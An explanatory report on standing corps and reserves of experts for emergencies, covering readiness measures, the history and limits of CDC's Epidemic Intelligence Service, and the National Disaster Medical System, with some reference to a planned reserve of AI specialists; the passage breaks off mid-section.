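# Standing Corps of Trained Experts as Emergency Response Capacity

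## What a standing expert corps is and how its readiness is measured

A standing corps of experts is a group of specialists whom a government employs full time, trains together and can send to an emergency. Governments also use looser arrangements, where doctors, engineers or computer scientists keep their own jobs but agree in advance to serve when an agency calls. Public health and disaster relief agencies have long used both. Since the 2010s governments have tried similar arrangements for failing public websites and for cyberattacks, and in June 2026 the White House ordered a reserve of artificial intelligence (AI) experts.

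All of them exist because an outbreak or a cyberattack can do most of its damage within days or weeks, while a government normally takes months to find a specialist, appoint them and complete a background check. Even the faster US hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI study of how federal agencies could bring in AI specialists during a crisis. An agency that starts recruiting on the first day of an emergency will probably get much of its help too late.

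The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to improvise in this way during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. It had no formal pool of trained people on call, according to *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security* (Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues, 2017), and it eventually sent 1,400 people on about 2,000 missions. *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions* reports that finding, training and sending staff strained the agency's personnel systems in the early months.

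### Corps, reserve, roster and surge capacity

In June 2015, during the Ebola epidemic, the CDC launched a Global Rapid Response Team. Its core of 18 dedicated responders is a small standing corps whose members can leave immediately and stay in the field for up to six months.

A reserve consists of experts who work elsewhere and have agreed in advance to serve when the government calls them. The National Disaster Medical System is one example. Its doctors and nurses generally work outside the federal government and serve as federal employees only intermittently, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress.

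A roster is only a list of possible responders, who may or may not be trained, vetted or free. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can draw on one called the Surge Capacity Force, with more than 7,600 volunteers from other federal agencies (FEMA, 2026). Humanitarian organizations often use the word more strictly. *Evolution of the humanitarian roster system for sexual and reproductive health* (Greer, Pai and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for lists of professionals whose qualifications, suitability and availability have already been assessed. It is safer to assume the looser meaning, because the number of names on a roster doesn't show whether anyone has assessed the people listed.

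Surge capacity is the number of people an organization can put to useful work within a stated time, beyond its normal staff. The CDC team's goal was to support an emergency with up to 50 surge staff at short notice. In *Health Systems' Surge Capacity*, Watson, Rudge and Coker (2013) reviewed the research on health systems and found no consistent definition of the term and little comparable data, which had held back attempts at a standard measure.

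Readiness also depends on which skills the experts have, not just on how many experts there are. The Office of Public Health Emergency Preparedness' *Medical Surge Capacity and Capability Handbook* separates surge capacity, the ability to treat large numbers of patients, from surge capability, the ability to treat patients with unusual or highly specialized needs. AI emergencies seem likely to require surge capability at least as often as surge capacity. The Institute for Law & AI sorts the relevant experts into eight groups, whose fields include model evaluation, hardware and data forensics. An agency that suspects a hidden trigger in an AI system could have fifty spare software engineers and still lack the specialist it needs.

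### What such a body needs

Full-time corps and reserves need largely the same parts, though they get them in different ways.

- Selection by skill. The CDC team can search its roster by technical skill and language, which helped it find Spanish and Portuguese speakers quickly for the Zika epidemic of 2015–2016. For a yellow fever outbreak in Angola it ran short of Portuguese speakers and partly filled the gap with Spanish speakers.
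- Shared training. Former US officials told the Institute for Law & AI that civilian reserves are particularly vulnerable to coordination failure, because their members come from different institutions and have little experience of working together. The institute suggests regular joint exercises, perhaps twice a year.
- Legal authority to act. The appointment or contract has to cover the work that the emergency will involve. US rules bar contractors from directing federal employees, for instance, so an expert on contract cannot run a government team.
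- Advance vetting. This usually means a security clearance (official permission to see classified information, which follows a background investigation) and a check for financial conflicts of interest.
- Equipment. An AI specialist needs a badge, a computer and accounts on the right systems. A medical team needs protective gear.
- Useful work between emergencies. Nearly 40 of the CDC's surge staff respond to humanitarian crises as part of their regular duties, and the team helps foreign health ministries build their own response systems. Reservists have their ordinary jobs.
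- A call-up procedure. Brinkerhoff (2005), in *Who Will Help the Emergency Responders?*, recounts a conversation with a Port Authority police officer whose colleagues found their way blocked by officers from another jurisdiction, who had arrived unasked and taken charge of part of the perimeter. FEMA's *Emergency Responder Convergence*, a training page, likewise warns that such arrivals can hamper access for the people and equipment that commanders did request.
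- A chain of command. Members need to know before they arrive who gives them orders, and to whom they may give orders themselves.

A reserve that lacks several of these parts is in practice a roster.

### Counting the people who would come

The number of members is the figure that agencies find easiest to publish, and it overstates what they can use. A better estimate multiplies it by three shares:

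usable responders = enrolled × share currently qualified × share free × share who accept

Each share is a fraction of the people who remain after the previous step. For example, the share free is the fraction of *qualified* members who could leave their other work.

In a hypothetical reserve of 1,000 people, 80 percent have up-to-date skills and training, half of those are free in a given week, and 60 percent of the free ones agree to serve. The reserve can then supply 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 240 responders. Availability limits the total most because it is the smallest share. The total would double to 480 if every qualified member were free, but would rise only to 400 if everyone who was free agreed to serve, and to 300 if every member were qualified. A ten-percentage-point increase also helps most when applied to availability, where it adds 48 responders, while recruiting 100 more people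 of the same kind adds 24.

Real figures suggest that availability is often the main limit on how many people a corps can send. In June 2026 FEMA reported nearly 20,000 trained and deployable personnel, but just over 5,700 of them, less than three in ten, could leave immediately for a 30-day deployment. FEMA described this as a good moment, with the second-highest number of available responders in five years. In November 2024, after two disasters, only 4 percent of FEMA's incident management workforce, its main field staff for disasters, was available, according to GAO. The two shares cover different groups of staff, so they do not show a trend. With availability at 4 percent instead of 50, the invented reserve of 1,000 would supply about 19 people.

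The CDC team deals with this by planning availability in advance. Each of its more than 400 surge staff is on call for two months a year. The organizers choose the months to suit each person's regular duties and to spread skills evenly. An even split would put about 67 people on call at any time, and the actual roster lists at least 50 each month. Supervisors also approve deployments during those months beforehand, which removes one common reason for refusal. The drawback is that the team plans on only about an eighth of its nominal strength.

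Acceptance of deployment is harder to estimate before an emergency. FEMA reported that nearly 98 percent of its reservists accepted new two-year terms in 2026, but agreeing to stay enrolled is a much smaller commitment than leaving home within a week.

The qualified share is also hard to measure, and the US armed forces have struggled with it for decades. The Army divides a unit's available soldiers by the number required, does the same for available soldiers with the right job qualification, rates the supply of senior ranks, and reports the worst of the three results. Usrey (2014), in *Changing personnel readiness reporting to measure capability*, gives the example of a unit with 91 percent of its required soldiers available, which earns the top rating, but which must report the third level because only 73 percent are both available and qualified. The Marine Corps also takes the lowest of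 several percentages. Semper Admin Portal's *Unit Readiness Reporting*, a guide for Marine Corps administrators, lists two common errors: averaging the percentages, and undercounting people who are in hospital, in transit or deployed elsewhere.

Usrey, an Army colonel, objected that the qualification figure measured paperwork. A soldier counted as qualified only if a personnel clerk had matched their name to the correct slot in a database. Among 55 brigades that deployed between 2008 and 2012, 70 percent had reported below the top level beforehand because of this figure, yet all of them had the top rating in their first report after deploying. Late postings might explain some of that jump. But when the Army's personnel command reviewed a separate group of units in 2012, its commander noted that virtually every affected unit already had the right soldiers. Usrey also pointed out that an absent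 soldier lowered two of the Army's figures. The same double counting would make the headcount formula inaccurate if each share were calculated from the whole membership.

Paper records can also overstate readiness. Volunteers for the disaster medical reserve had to take an online course on putting on and removing protective equipment, and GAO found that the health department could not tell whether the course worked until responders were in the field. For an AI reserve, performance in a realistic exercise would be better evidence of readiness than a list of completed modules.

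Enrollment targets need similar care. *Building systems for preparedness* notes that public health agencies in rich countries sometimes track "roster completeness", but this measure is useful only if the target is sound. GAO criticized the disaster medical reserve's 2018 target of 6,290 people because the department had set it without identifying the critical skills it needed. The target also did not account for simultaneous emergencies or the availability of other medical responders. The department later lowered it to 4,575. In March 2026 the reserve had 3,569 members, and by May its managers had stopped hiring so that they could spend limited money on keeping those members trained and deployable. The formula partly supports that choice. If a fixed training budget covers 800 people, raising enrollment from 1,000 to 1,200 lowers the qualified share from 80 to 67 percent without adding any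 qualified members.

### Time to useful work

A headcount means little without a deadline. Time to useful work is the period between an agency's request for a person and that person's first real contribution:

time to useful work = identifying + appointing + clearing + equipping + briefing

The simple sum applies only if the steps follow one another. An agency can save time by running some of them in parallel, but it saves far more by finishing them before the emergency.

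| Step | What an agency can do beforehand | What remains on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Record each person's skills, languages and experience | Match people to the incident and ask who is free |
| Appointing | Complete an as-needed appointment or sign a retainer contract | Issue the call-up and get the employer to release the person |
| Clearing | Finish the background investigation and a general conflict-of-interest review | Check for ties to the companies involved |
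| Equipping | Issue a badge, a computer and standard accounts | Open access to the affected systems and arrange travel |
| Briefing | Teach ethics rules, the handling of secrets and the chain of command | Explain the incident and assign a task |

In another invented example, an unprepared agency might need 10 + 60 + 120 + 15 + 5 = 210 days, and a prepared one 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 5 days. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "zero-hour" staff for people who have completed the advance steps. They keep their ordinary jobs, and the agency pays them only for the hours they serve. Even issuing badges, accounts and computers normally takes a few weeks, so the routine steps matter too.

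Well-prepared groups can realistically meet deadlines of a few days. The United Nations Population Fund expects members of its emergency roster to be able to deploy within 48 to 72 hours. The CDC team sent its first responders to Haiti two days after Hurricane Matthew struck in October 2016, helped by staff who had worked there since the 2010 earthquake. Written procedures also matter. Greer and colleagues cite a CDC review of the team's missions between 2016 and 2018, which found that a lack of defined procedures had slowed some deployments.

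Preparation also expires. For example, a contractor who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. Skills fade too, especially in a fast-moving field like AI. If a fifth of the qualified members (another invented rate) fell out of date each year without retraining, only about half of a fully qualified reserve would still be qualified after three years.

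### Permanent staff or outsiders

Permanent staff have already gone through most of the steps in the table. They know the agency and its procedures, are loyal to its mission, and can stay in place. During the Ebola epidemic, the CDC typically sent people for 30 days at a time, and the constant rotation disrupted relationships with local governments and partner organizations.

A standing corps is also expensive in quiet years, and budget holders tend to see idle capacity as waste. A paper in the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Surge Capacity* (2010) describes how American hospitals had eliminated all their spare capacity to cut overheads. The problem is worse for AI because leading researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries are capped at six. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively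 expensive and probably impossible under current pay limits. It adds that the people with the most current knowledge are usually those working on the newest systems, most of them outside government. A specialist who leaves that work for a permanent government post may fall behind. These arguments are strong against a permanent staff of hundreds but much weaker against a core of twenty or thirty.

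Outside experts keep their technical skills current without the government paying for it, but they can forget how the government works, or never learn it. Many hold shares or stock options in AI companies. The engineer who best understands a malfunctioning model probably works for the company that built it, so the people with the most expertise also tend to have conflicts of interest. Many researchers at the leading companies are also foreign nationals, who cannot get a US security clearance.

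Relying on outside experts works worst in an emergency when every employer needs the same people at once. Brinkerhoff argued that in a catastrophe, neighboring fire and police departments that have agreed to help each other all need their responders at home, so borrowed help "works only when it is not needed". That phrase overstates his argument, since he accepts that such agreements work well for single, smaller incidents. For large incidents the argument is strong, and it also applies to AI. A company whose systems are under attack has good reason to keep its security staff, and several federal agencies may be competing for the few people it would lend. A central reserve could settle the competition among agencies, but it could do much less about employers keeping their staff, except by recruiting from many employers as well as from universities and research institutes.

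The CDC compromises by keeping 18 full-time responders for common events and some 400 colleagues on call for rarer, bigger ones. The Institute for Law & AI finds that federal hiring managers may lack the knowledge to judge AI specialists quickly, so in an AI emergency a similar full-time core would also have to pick the right outside experts, give them tasks and recognize when their advice is wrong. The number of government staff able to do this limits how many outsiders an agency can use.

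## The Epidemic Intelligence Service

CDC started the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a standing corps, in 1951, more than sixty years before it set up the Global Rapid Response Team. The service hires physicians, scientists, nurses and veterinarians for two years and teaches them epidemiology, the study of how and why disease spreads through a population, mostly on the job. Each officer holds an ordinary public health post, at CDC or in a health department, and leaves it for a few weeks when an outbreak elsewhere needs investigators. In early 2026 the service had 95 officers and 4,175 alumni, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026).

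### A shortage of epidemiologists and a war

Alexander Langmuir became CDC's chief epidemiologist in 1949, three years after the agency was founded as the Communicable Disease Center. It had grown out of a wartime program against malaria, and its founders wanted it to supply the states with experts on every communicable disease, but it did not have them. In his 1980 memoir, *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control*, Langmuir recalled that an intensive search in the first year produced two young physicians who were interested but untrained. The country had few epidemiologists, and almost all of them had jobs. *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive* (Kelsey, 2006), a history of the officers who ran the service from day to day, reports that CDC also had a poor reputation in the field. Langmuir's friends had told him it was the last place to go.

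The obvious remedy was to train beginners, but Langmuir could not get the money at first. Hamilton (2006), in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service*, writes that Langmuir then changed his argument, saying that the United States needed trained people who could detect and respond to a secret biological attack, presumably by the Soviet bloc. Hamilton directed the service when he wrote this, and most of the histories come from insiders like him.

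Langmuir was well placed to make this case. From 1947 he had served on a top-secret military committee on biological warfare, which concluded that such weapons were a distinct threat to the country. Soon after the Korean War began in June 1950, the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, also put him on a civil defense committee. He reasoned that health departments already had too few epidemiologists for normal times and would need many more in an attack, so even a slight chance of one was reason enough to start training them.

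The remedy was also useful in peacetime. By Kelsey's account, Langmuir reasoned that practicing on ordinary outbreaks would prepare officers for a deliberate one. An investigator has to ask much the same questions in either case. Hamilton quotes Langmuir as writing that the ultimate objective was a wider understanding of epidemiologic approaches to disease control "in war and peace".

*Biological Warfare Defense*, a March 1952 article by Langmuir and Justin Andrews, CDC's deputy director, presented the subject to the wider profession. The first officers had already been at work for eight months, so the article publicized the rationale for an existing service. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memo to two colleagues about forty years later, Langmuir described the article as an effort to demystify biological warfare and to plead for a small measure of preparedness. The article made the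 front page in San Francisco but, in his judgment, had no permanent impact. The civil defense program withered and most doctors went on ignoring the subject, but the service survived, probably because it had other work to do.

Accounts differ on where the Epidemic Intelligence Service's money came from. Hamilton writes that Congress provided funding in response to the biodefense argument, and Kelsey also mentions "germ warfare" funds. Langmuir writes in his memoir that all the money came from programs against particular diseases and that none was ever set aside for training. These accounts may describe different years. The budget determined where officers went, so when CDC received substantial funds for immunization, it placed more officers in state and local health departments.

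The Korean War also supplied the recruits. A draft of physicians was due to take effect in July 1951, and in one week in early September 1950 Langmuir received a series of applications from doctors who preferred to serve their time in epidemiology. He wrote to medical schools and schools of public health seeking more applicants. In July 1951, 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in Atlanta.

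A government that copies the service today would have no draft to help it recruit, which is a serious weakness in the example. But the service kept recruiting after the United States ended the draft in 1973. Langmuir counts 391 physicians who joined between 1961 and 1970, and 384 between 1971 and 1980. The service's reputation seems to have attracted recruits once the draft no longer did, although it had twenty years to build that reputation first.

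### Two years of training through service

CDC selected 47 officers from 340 applicants for the class of 2025 and 40 from 274 for the class of 2026, or about one in seven each time. Earlier classes were larger but about as selective. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*, a review of fieldwork from 2005 to 2014, reports classes of approximately 80 officers chosen from more than 500 applicants.

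Langmuir also relied on candidates to select themselves. He told them they would be on call for two years, would have little chance to practice clinical medicine, and could not negotiate in advance where they would be posted. Many chose the armed forces instead. He wrote that those who stayed were adventuresome and willing to travel.

The mix of recruits has changed since then. Physicians made up 85 percent of the 1,091 officers who joined in the first three decades. Langmuir defended that preference in 1980, arguing that a broadly based epidemiologist needs a thorough grounding in medicine. In the class of 2026, only 9 of the 40 officers are physicians, while 26 are scientists with doctorates in fields from molecular biology to geography.

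Training starts with a course that now lasts about four weeks, according to *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*. It covers surveillance (the continuous collection and analysis of disease reports), outbreak investigation, communication and emergency response. In 1951 CDC had too few staff to teach it, so it borrowed professors from Johns Hopkins University, who worked through past epidemics as case studies. Langmuir later put pairs of officers, most with only a year's experience, in charge of small groups because he thought people learned more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one. These officers started three weeks early, reworked every problem and had to add at least one more. The course contained almost nothing about how CDC or the Public Health Service was organized, because Langmuir believed officers would learn this on the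 job.

Officers spend about 5 percent of the two years in classroom teaching and the rest doing paid work in a post. They list their preferences, and the program's leaders match them to openings, much as new doctors are matched to hospitals. Of the 95 officers serving in 2025–26, 53 were at CDC's own offices, 27 were in state or territorial health departments, and nearly all the others were with cities, counties, tribes and similar partners. In the newer class, 26 of 47 members went to posts outside CDC, compared with 16 of 48 in the class before.

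These posts came with conditions that Langmuir called severe. An officer had to be on call for epidemics at all times and could expect to be called more than once a year. A state that took an officer had to accept that CDC might call the officer away at short notice. Some state health officers worried about this, but CDC rarely relaxed the rule. The rule settled in advance whether a host would release someone, a question that with a reserve usually comes up in the middle of the emergency.

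Beginners can do this work only with close supervision. Langmuir took the structure from the teaching hospital, where an intern is directly responsible for a patient while senior doctors guide the treatment. An officer in the field reported administratively to the host but could speak freely to CDC's specialists about the science. Every spring since 1952, the officers have presented their findings at a conference in Atlanta. In the early years, each speaker got ten minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion that was often, in Langmuir's words, "relentlessly critical".

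### How a state gets help

CDC normally cannot enter a state to investigate an outbreak unless the state invites it. The invitation leads to an Epi-Aid, short for epidemiologic assistance.

1. A health authority with an urgent problem asks CDC for help. In 1951 Langmuir asked each state to name a single person who could make the request, and that person became known as the state epidemiologist.
2. CDC assembles a team with at least one officer and specialists in the suspected disease or hazard. In the early years it also sent a memorandum the same day to every official who needed to know, a list that soon passed 200 names.
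3. The team joins local staff, usually on site, for one to three weeks, according to CDC's *Epidemiologic Assistance (Epi-Aids)*.
4. The investigators count the cases and measure the population in which they arose. They then look for what the sick people have in common and the healthy people lack.
5. The team gives its findings to the health authority, which decides what to do. Control measures remain the state's responsibility.

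The service's speed was part of its appeal from the start. Langmuir recalled that state health officers were astonished to find a young epidemiologist in their office the morning after they called, and sometimes the same day. The service could respond this quickly because it had identified, appointed and equipped the epidemiologist months earlier.

CDC had to win this role from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, which had investigated epidemics for half a century. When CDC's staff asked whether NIH would answer every request from a state, NIH officials replied, "Certainly not. Only the interesting ones." CDC promised to answer all of them and was soon handling nearly every request. Langmuir regarded even false alarms as useful training.

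Epi-Aids have come to cover a wider range of problems. By Hamilton's count, all the Epi-Aids of 1952–1956 concerned infectious disease, compared with 80 percent in 2001–2005. CDC's examples for fiscal year 2025 include a measles outbreak in Texas, severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, drug overdoses in Maryland, and guests exposed to bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park.

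### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

The service became well known for investigating the first polio vaccine. Reported US polio cases had peaked at about 50,000 in 1952. On April 12, 1955, Jonas Salk's vaccine went into public use amid great celebration. It contained poliovirus that manufacturers had inactivated with formalin, a disinfecting chemical. Langmuir had already planned how to track polio cases, largely because he expected some vaccine failures.

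On April 25 CDC heard of a baby in Chicago who had polio and had received the vaccine nine days before. An epidemiologist from the service arrived the next morning. The following day an officer in Napa, California, telephoned to report a second case, and by the end of that day six cases had been reported.

Six cases did not prove that the vaccine was to blame, because polio was common and some children would have caught it around the time of their injection anyway. One way to tell the difference is to compare manufacturers. If the vaccine was not the cause, the cases should be spread among the makers roughly in proportion to the number of children who received each product. A concentration of cases among children who received one company's vaccine points to a fault at that company.

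That comparison needs prompt reports from the whole country, with the date of each injection and the maker's name. Langmuir set up an emergency national surveillance program to collect them. Hamilton writes that he traveled to Washington to lobby for the program, while Schultz and Schaffner (2015) write in *Alexander Duncan Langmuir* that the Surgeon General asked him to create it. Every officer in the service worked on it, 32 in their first year and 11 in their second.

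By May 6, eleven days after the Chicago report, the investigators had identified vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California as the likely source. The authorities suspended distribution while they checked the factory and introduced new safety measures. According to CDC's *Timeline*, the officers helped trace 260 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine. Langmuir also forecast the size of the outbreak and the number of secondary cases, in which one person caught the infection from another. William Foege, a later CDC director, recalled that the forecast was very accurate.

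The investigation identified a dangerous product and gave the government grounds to resume vaccination with the other vaccines when some people wanted the whole campaign stopped. CDC credits the investigation with restoring public confidence and adds that reported polio cases halved by 1956, though the vaccine surely caused most of that fall. It is impossible to know how much later the manufacturers and health departments would have seen the pattern without the service. With six cases in about two days, somebody else might have noticed fairly soon. The national count would have been much harder to improvise, because it depended on 43 people who already knew the method and one another.

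It also left nobody for a second emergency.

Another investigation began with Karen Starko, an officer the service had placed in Arizona's health department. She asked in detail about the treatment of seven children with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that can follow influenza or chickenpox, and found that they had taken aspirin more often than similar children who stayed well. CDC specialists in Atlanta checked the idea against data they already had from Ohio and then ran a new study in Michigan, which supported it. CDC published the first findings in 1980. Kelsey reports that the aspirin industry fought to delay them and that CDC came under pressure to soften its conclusion. An investigator on a manufacturer's payroll would have found that pressure much harder to resist. Warning labels appeared in 1986, and cases then fell sharply.

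### Larger emergencies

In 2001 the service had to respond to a biological attack, the threat that had justified its creation. Two officers went to New York on September 11, and 34 more followed three days later to watch for unusual illness at 15 hospitals, in case someone had used the World Trade Center attacks to hide the release of a germ. On October 4 Florida reported a possible case of inhaled anthrax, and the officer already stationed there began work immediately. When an employee at NBC's New York studios turned out to have skin anthrax, ten of the officers at the hospitals joined that investigation. In all, 113 officers worked in the field on the anthrax letters, and most of the others staffed operations centers.

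During the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003, 102 of the 161 officers took part in CDC's response, 17 of them abroad. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the service made 105 field deployments in six weeks. Joshua Mott, the service's chief, told Federal News Network that every officer in two successive classes had some part in the response to Ebola in West Africa.

These are high rates of participation. During the SARS outbreak, 63 percent of the service's officers helped at some point, while fewer than three in ten of FEMA's trained staff were free to leave immediately on one day in June 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the first figure covers a whole outbreak and the second a single day. Still, one would expect the service's rate to be higher, because an officer's post exists partly so that the officer can leave it, and two years is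 short enough that most people will accept being on call throughout.

### COVID-19

These emergencies were all either local or small enough for a hundred or so investigators to make a difference, but COVID-19 was neither. Officers did their usual work at first, joining other CDC investigators in late February and March 2020 at nursing homes near Seattle where the virus was killing residents. At one home they found that about half of the infected residents had no symptoms on the day they were tested, so isolating only people with a fever or a cough would miss many who could spread the virus. That is about as much as a field investigation can be expected to find, and it came early enough to be useful.

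Once the virus was widespread, the service was far too small to trace its spread. Its 2022 and 2023 classes had 172 officers combined, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* (2023). A corps of that size would have had three or four people per state. At the January 2021 peak, the United States recorded more than 200,000 new cases a day, or over 1,100 for each of 172 officers. Tracing the contacts of that many patients takes tens of thousands of people with a few days of training, and a doctorate adds little to the work.

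The Epi-Aid also depends on few states needing a team at the same time, which allows CDC to send one from Atlanta for three weeks. When every state has the same emergency, CDC has to ration its investigators, and an officer it has placed in a health department is probably more valuable staying there.

Some of the limits were unrelated to the number of officers. CDC's first test kits were faulty, and investigators could not count infections without working tests. Officers also could not order anyone to act on their findings, because state and local governments had authority over control measures. Caring for patients was the job of hospitals and, in some places, the government's disaster medical teams.

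The service's alumni may have contributed more to the pandemic response than its serving officers did. Many alumni were running state epidemiology offices or advising governors. It is very hard to say how much difference their training made.

### What the evidence on results can support

CDC conducted 807 Epi-Aids between 2005 and 2014, or about 80 a year, and just under half led to an article in a scientific journal. These figures show that states kept asking for help and that the work was often good enough to publish, but they do not measure how many people avoided illness as a result. A simple comparison of outbreaks with and without an Epi-Aid would not measure this reliably either, because states presumably ask for help with the worst outbreaks.

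More than a third of current state epidemiologists and 44 percent of state public health veterinarians are alumni of the service, and CDC reports that about 90 percent of graduates continue in jobs related to public health. Again, there is no comparison group. The service picks one applicant in seven from a pool of people who mostly hold doctorates and already want this career, so many of them would have become senior officials anyway. CDC could better estimate the program's effect on careers by following the finalists it narrowly rejected to see how many reached similar posts.

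Langmuir was unusually frank about this problem. In 1980 he published the occupations of 979 former officers and declined to calculate a success rate.

| Where 979 former officers worked in 1980 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice or business | 296 | 30% |
| University faculty, full time | 278 | 28% |
| Federal government (144 of them at CDC) | 206 | 21% |
| Other health agencies or groups | 74 | 8% |
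| State or local health departments | 61 | 6% |
| Residency or further study | 59 | 6% |
| Other | 5 | 1% |

He asked whether a doctor in private practice who reports the first case of a new epidemic is a failure, and whether someone who had meant to work for a state all along is a success. He did not think anyone could answer. The table shows that after nearly thirty years only 61 alumni worked in state and local health departments, the bodies the service was supposed to help most. They tended to hold senior posts, and CDC could reach them quickly because they already knew its staff. But they were few, and the current figure of one state epidemiologist in three is also consistent with a small number of alumni in a few dozen important jobs.

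Langmuir also noticed that epidemiologists who could work well with communities were soon promoted from field work to administrative posts and had to be replaced. He did not think the service could ever meet the national need, or should try to. He advised every large health agency to run and fund its own training program.

He also wrote that in a true national disaster, the 61 alumni in state and local departments and the 206 in the federal government would form a disciplined cadre, and the other 712 would be a "substantial reservoir" of extra staff. He expected the vast majority of those 712 to respond to a call. CDC gave this as its reason for paying former officers' expenses to attend the annual conference.

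This was a fairly optimistic hope, since membership of the service ends after two years and the 712 alumni had signed nothing that obliged them to return. Many had patients or students of their own, whom an epidemic would also affect. Some had not investigated an outbreak for twenty years. By the definitions used for other emergency bodies, the alumni are a roster, though an unusually good one, because they have all had the same training and many of them know each other. CDC could probably turn part of the roster into a real reserve by signing agreements with willing alumni and retraining them every few years.

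### Programs in other countries

Many other governments have adopted the model. Between 1980 and 2015, CDC supported 48 two-year field epidemiology programs, which together covered 60 countries and produced more than 3,000 graduates, according to Schultz and Schaffner. EIS officers also worked abroad themselves. More than 100 took part in the ten-year campaign that eradicated smallpox, and at least 50 served at a cholera research laboratory in what is now Bangladesh.

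The spread of these programs is evidence that health ministries find them worth having, although CDC's support must have made the decision easier. It also suggests that the method does not depend on Langmuir's personality or the US military draft.

In *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada*, a March 2026 evaluation of Canada's program, all 22 trainees reported having worked on field investigations. Together they had investigated 145 outbreaks, an average of 6.6 each, though individual totals ranged from one to fifty. After graduation, the pace dropped to about one outbreak per person every two years. One graduate recalled developing most of the field guides and response documents for COVID-19 at work, and another led the epidemiology for a community response and helped build a tool to find clusters of infection.

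Only 55 percent agreed that the program had prepared them adequately for field investigations. That figure is imprecise because the group was so small. It also relies on the graduates' own judgment, with no comparison group of similar epidemiologists from outside the program. Still, it is lower than a reader of the American histories would guess, and most of those histories come from people who ran or loved the service. If American alumni have had a similar drop in fieldwork, many of the people Langmuir counted on as a reservoir would be badly out of practice.

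### Cuts and a smaller service, 2025–2026

The service nearly lost many of its officers twice in 2025. In February the Trump administration dismissed thousands of recently hired federal employees. CDC officials warned first-year officers that they would be among them, but the officers kept their jobs. The health department described the wider dismissals as part of the president's effort to restructure and streamline the government.

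On October 10, during a government shutdown, more than a thousand CDC employees, including officers of the service, received layoff notices. Within about a day the department withdrew roughly 700 of the notices, including those to the officers, and blamed a coding error. It defended the remaining layoffs as a way to close wasteful or duplicative offices, and said the employees' own divisions had classed them as non-essential.

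The February episode exposed a weakness in the design. Federal employees have the least job protection when they are new, and a service that replaces its members every two years always has about half of them in their first year. A dismissed class would also be slow to replace, because CDC takes in recruits only in July and chooses them many months ahead.

The threats may have discouraged applicants. Applications fell by about a fifth between the class of 2025 and the class of 2026. According to CDC, it took applications for the class of 2027 between March and June 2026. If it kept the same calendar a year earlier, the class of 2026 applied just after the February 2025 warnings. The drop could also have other causes, such as a general loss of interest in federal careers.

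Most of the decline predates the change of administration, however. The service shrank from 172 officers in the classes of 2022 and 2023 to 95 in the classes of 2024 and 2025, a drop of 45 percent. The class of 2024 would have started in July 2024, and in July 2025 it had only 48 members, compared with an average of 86 for the two classes before it. Unless many officers left during their first year, CDC had already cut its intake almost in half by the time that class started.

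The service is still working and recruiting. In April 2026 it held its annual conference and marked its 75th anniversary (CDC, 2026). Officer Myra Brooks presented findings there on a nationwide outbreak of infant botulism from contaminated baby formula, which hospitalized 48 infants in 17 states, according to CDC. Many needed continuing care after they went home.

The class of 2025 had 47 officers and the class of 2026 had 40, so the service has had at most 87 members from those two classes since the summer of 2026. CDC used 102 officers against SARS and had 113 in the field for the anthrax letters. CDC could not match either response today with the service alone, even if it sent every officer.

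## Disaster medical teams in the United States

The Epidemic Intelligence Service, CDC's full-time corps, investigates outbreaks but leaves most treatment to others. When a disaster overwhelms a region's hospitals, the federal government can call up the National Disaster Medical System (NDMS), a reserve of about 3,600 doctors, nurses and other specialists who leave their ordinary jobs for up to two weeks at a time. Because they work for many employers, NDMS is a closer guide than the Epidemic Intelligence Service to running a reserve of outside experts.

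The system began in 1984 as part of the US Public Health Service. Its founders wanted it to support state and local health agencies in natural disasters, and to back up military and veterans' hospitals if too many wounded came home from a war overseas. The government later added terrorist attacks to the system's mission, along with large public events such as party conventions, where teams stand by.

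The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sorts members into five types of team. GAO counted the members in each type of team in December 2019 and compared the totals with the department's targets.

| Team | Main work | Members, December 2019 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster Medical Assistance Team | Treats patients where local hospitals need help | 2,703 | 4,845 |
| Trauma and Critical Care Team | Provides surgery and emergency care | 212 | 354 |
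| Disaster Mortuary Operational Response Team | Identifies the dead and supports local mortuaries | 611 | 860 |
| Victim Information Center Team | Gathers dental X-rays and other records that help identify the dead | 51 | 52 |
| National Veterinary Response Team | Treats working animals, such as search dogs | 90 | 179 |
| Total | | 3,667 | 6,290 |

### How a civilian becomes a federal employee

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS, runs the National Disaster Medical System. Its recruitment page, *Become a Part of the National Disaster Medical System!*, describes work ranging from relieving a crowded emergency department to moving patients out of danger. Nurses who want to join apply through a federal job posting. HHS appoints successful applicants as intermittent employees, who must pass a set of online courses before deploying.

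Hiring can take more than a year. Congress tried to speed it up in 2018 and again in 2019 with a direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the competitive rating and ranking of applicants. Under the 2018 authority, 1,447 people accepted job offers. By March 18, 2020, five days after the president declared COVID-19 a national emergency, HHS had finished hiring most of them, but 163 were still in the process, including some who had received their offers more than 16 months earlier.

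HHS also gave all 1,447 people two-year terms instead of the indefinite appointments it had used before, so its hiring staff would have to process every renewal. The two offices involved each told GAO that the other had chosen the shorter terms.

Once HHS activates a member, several legal protections apply.

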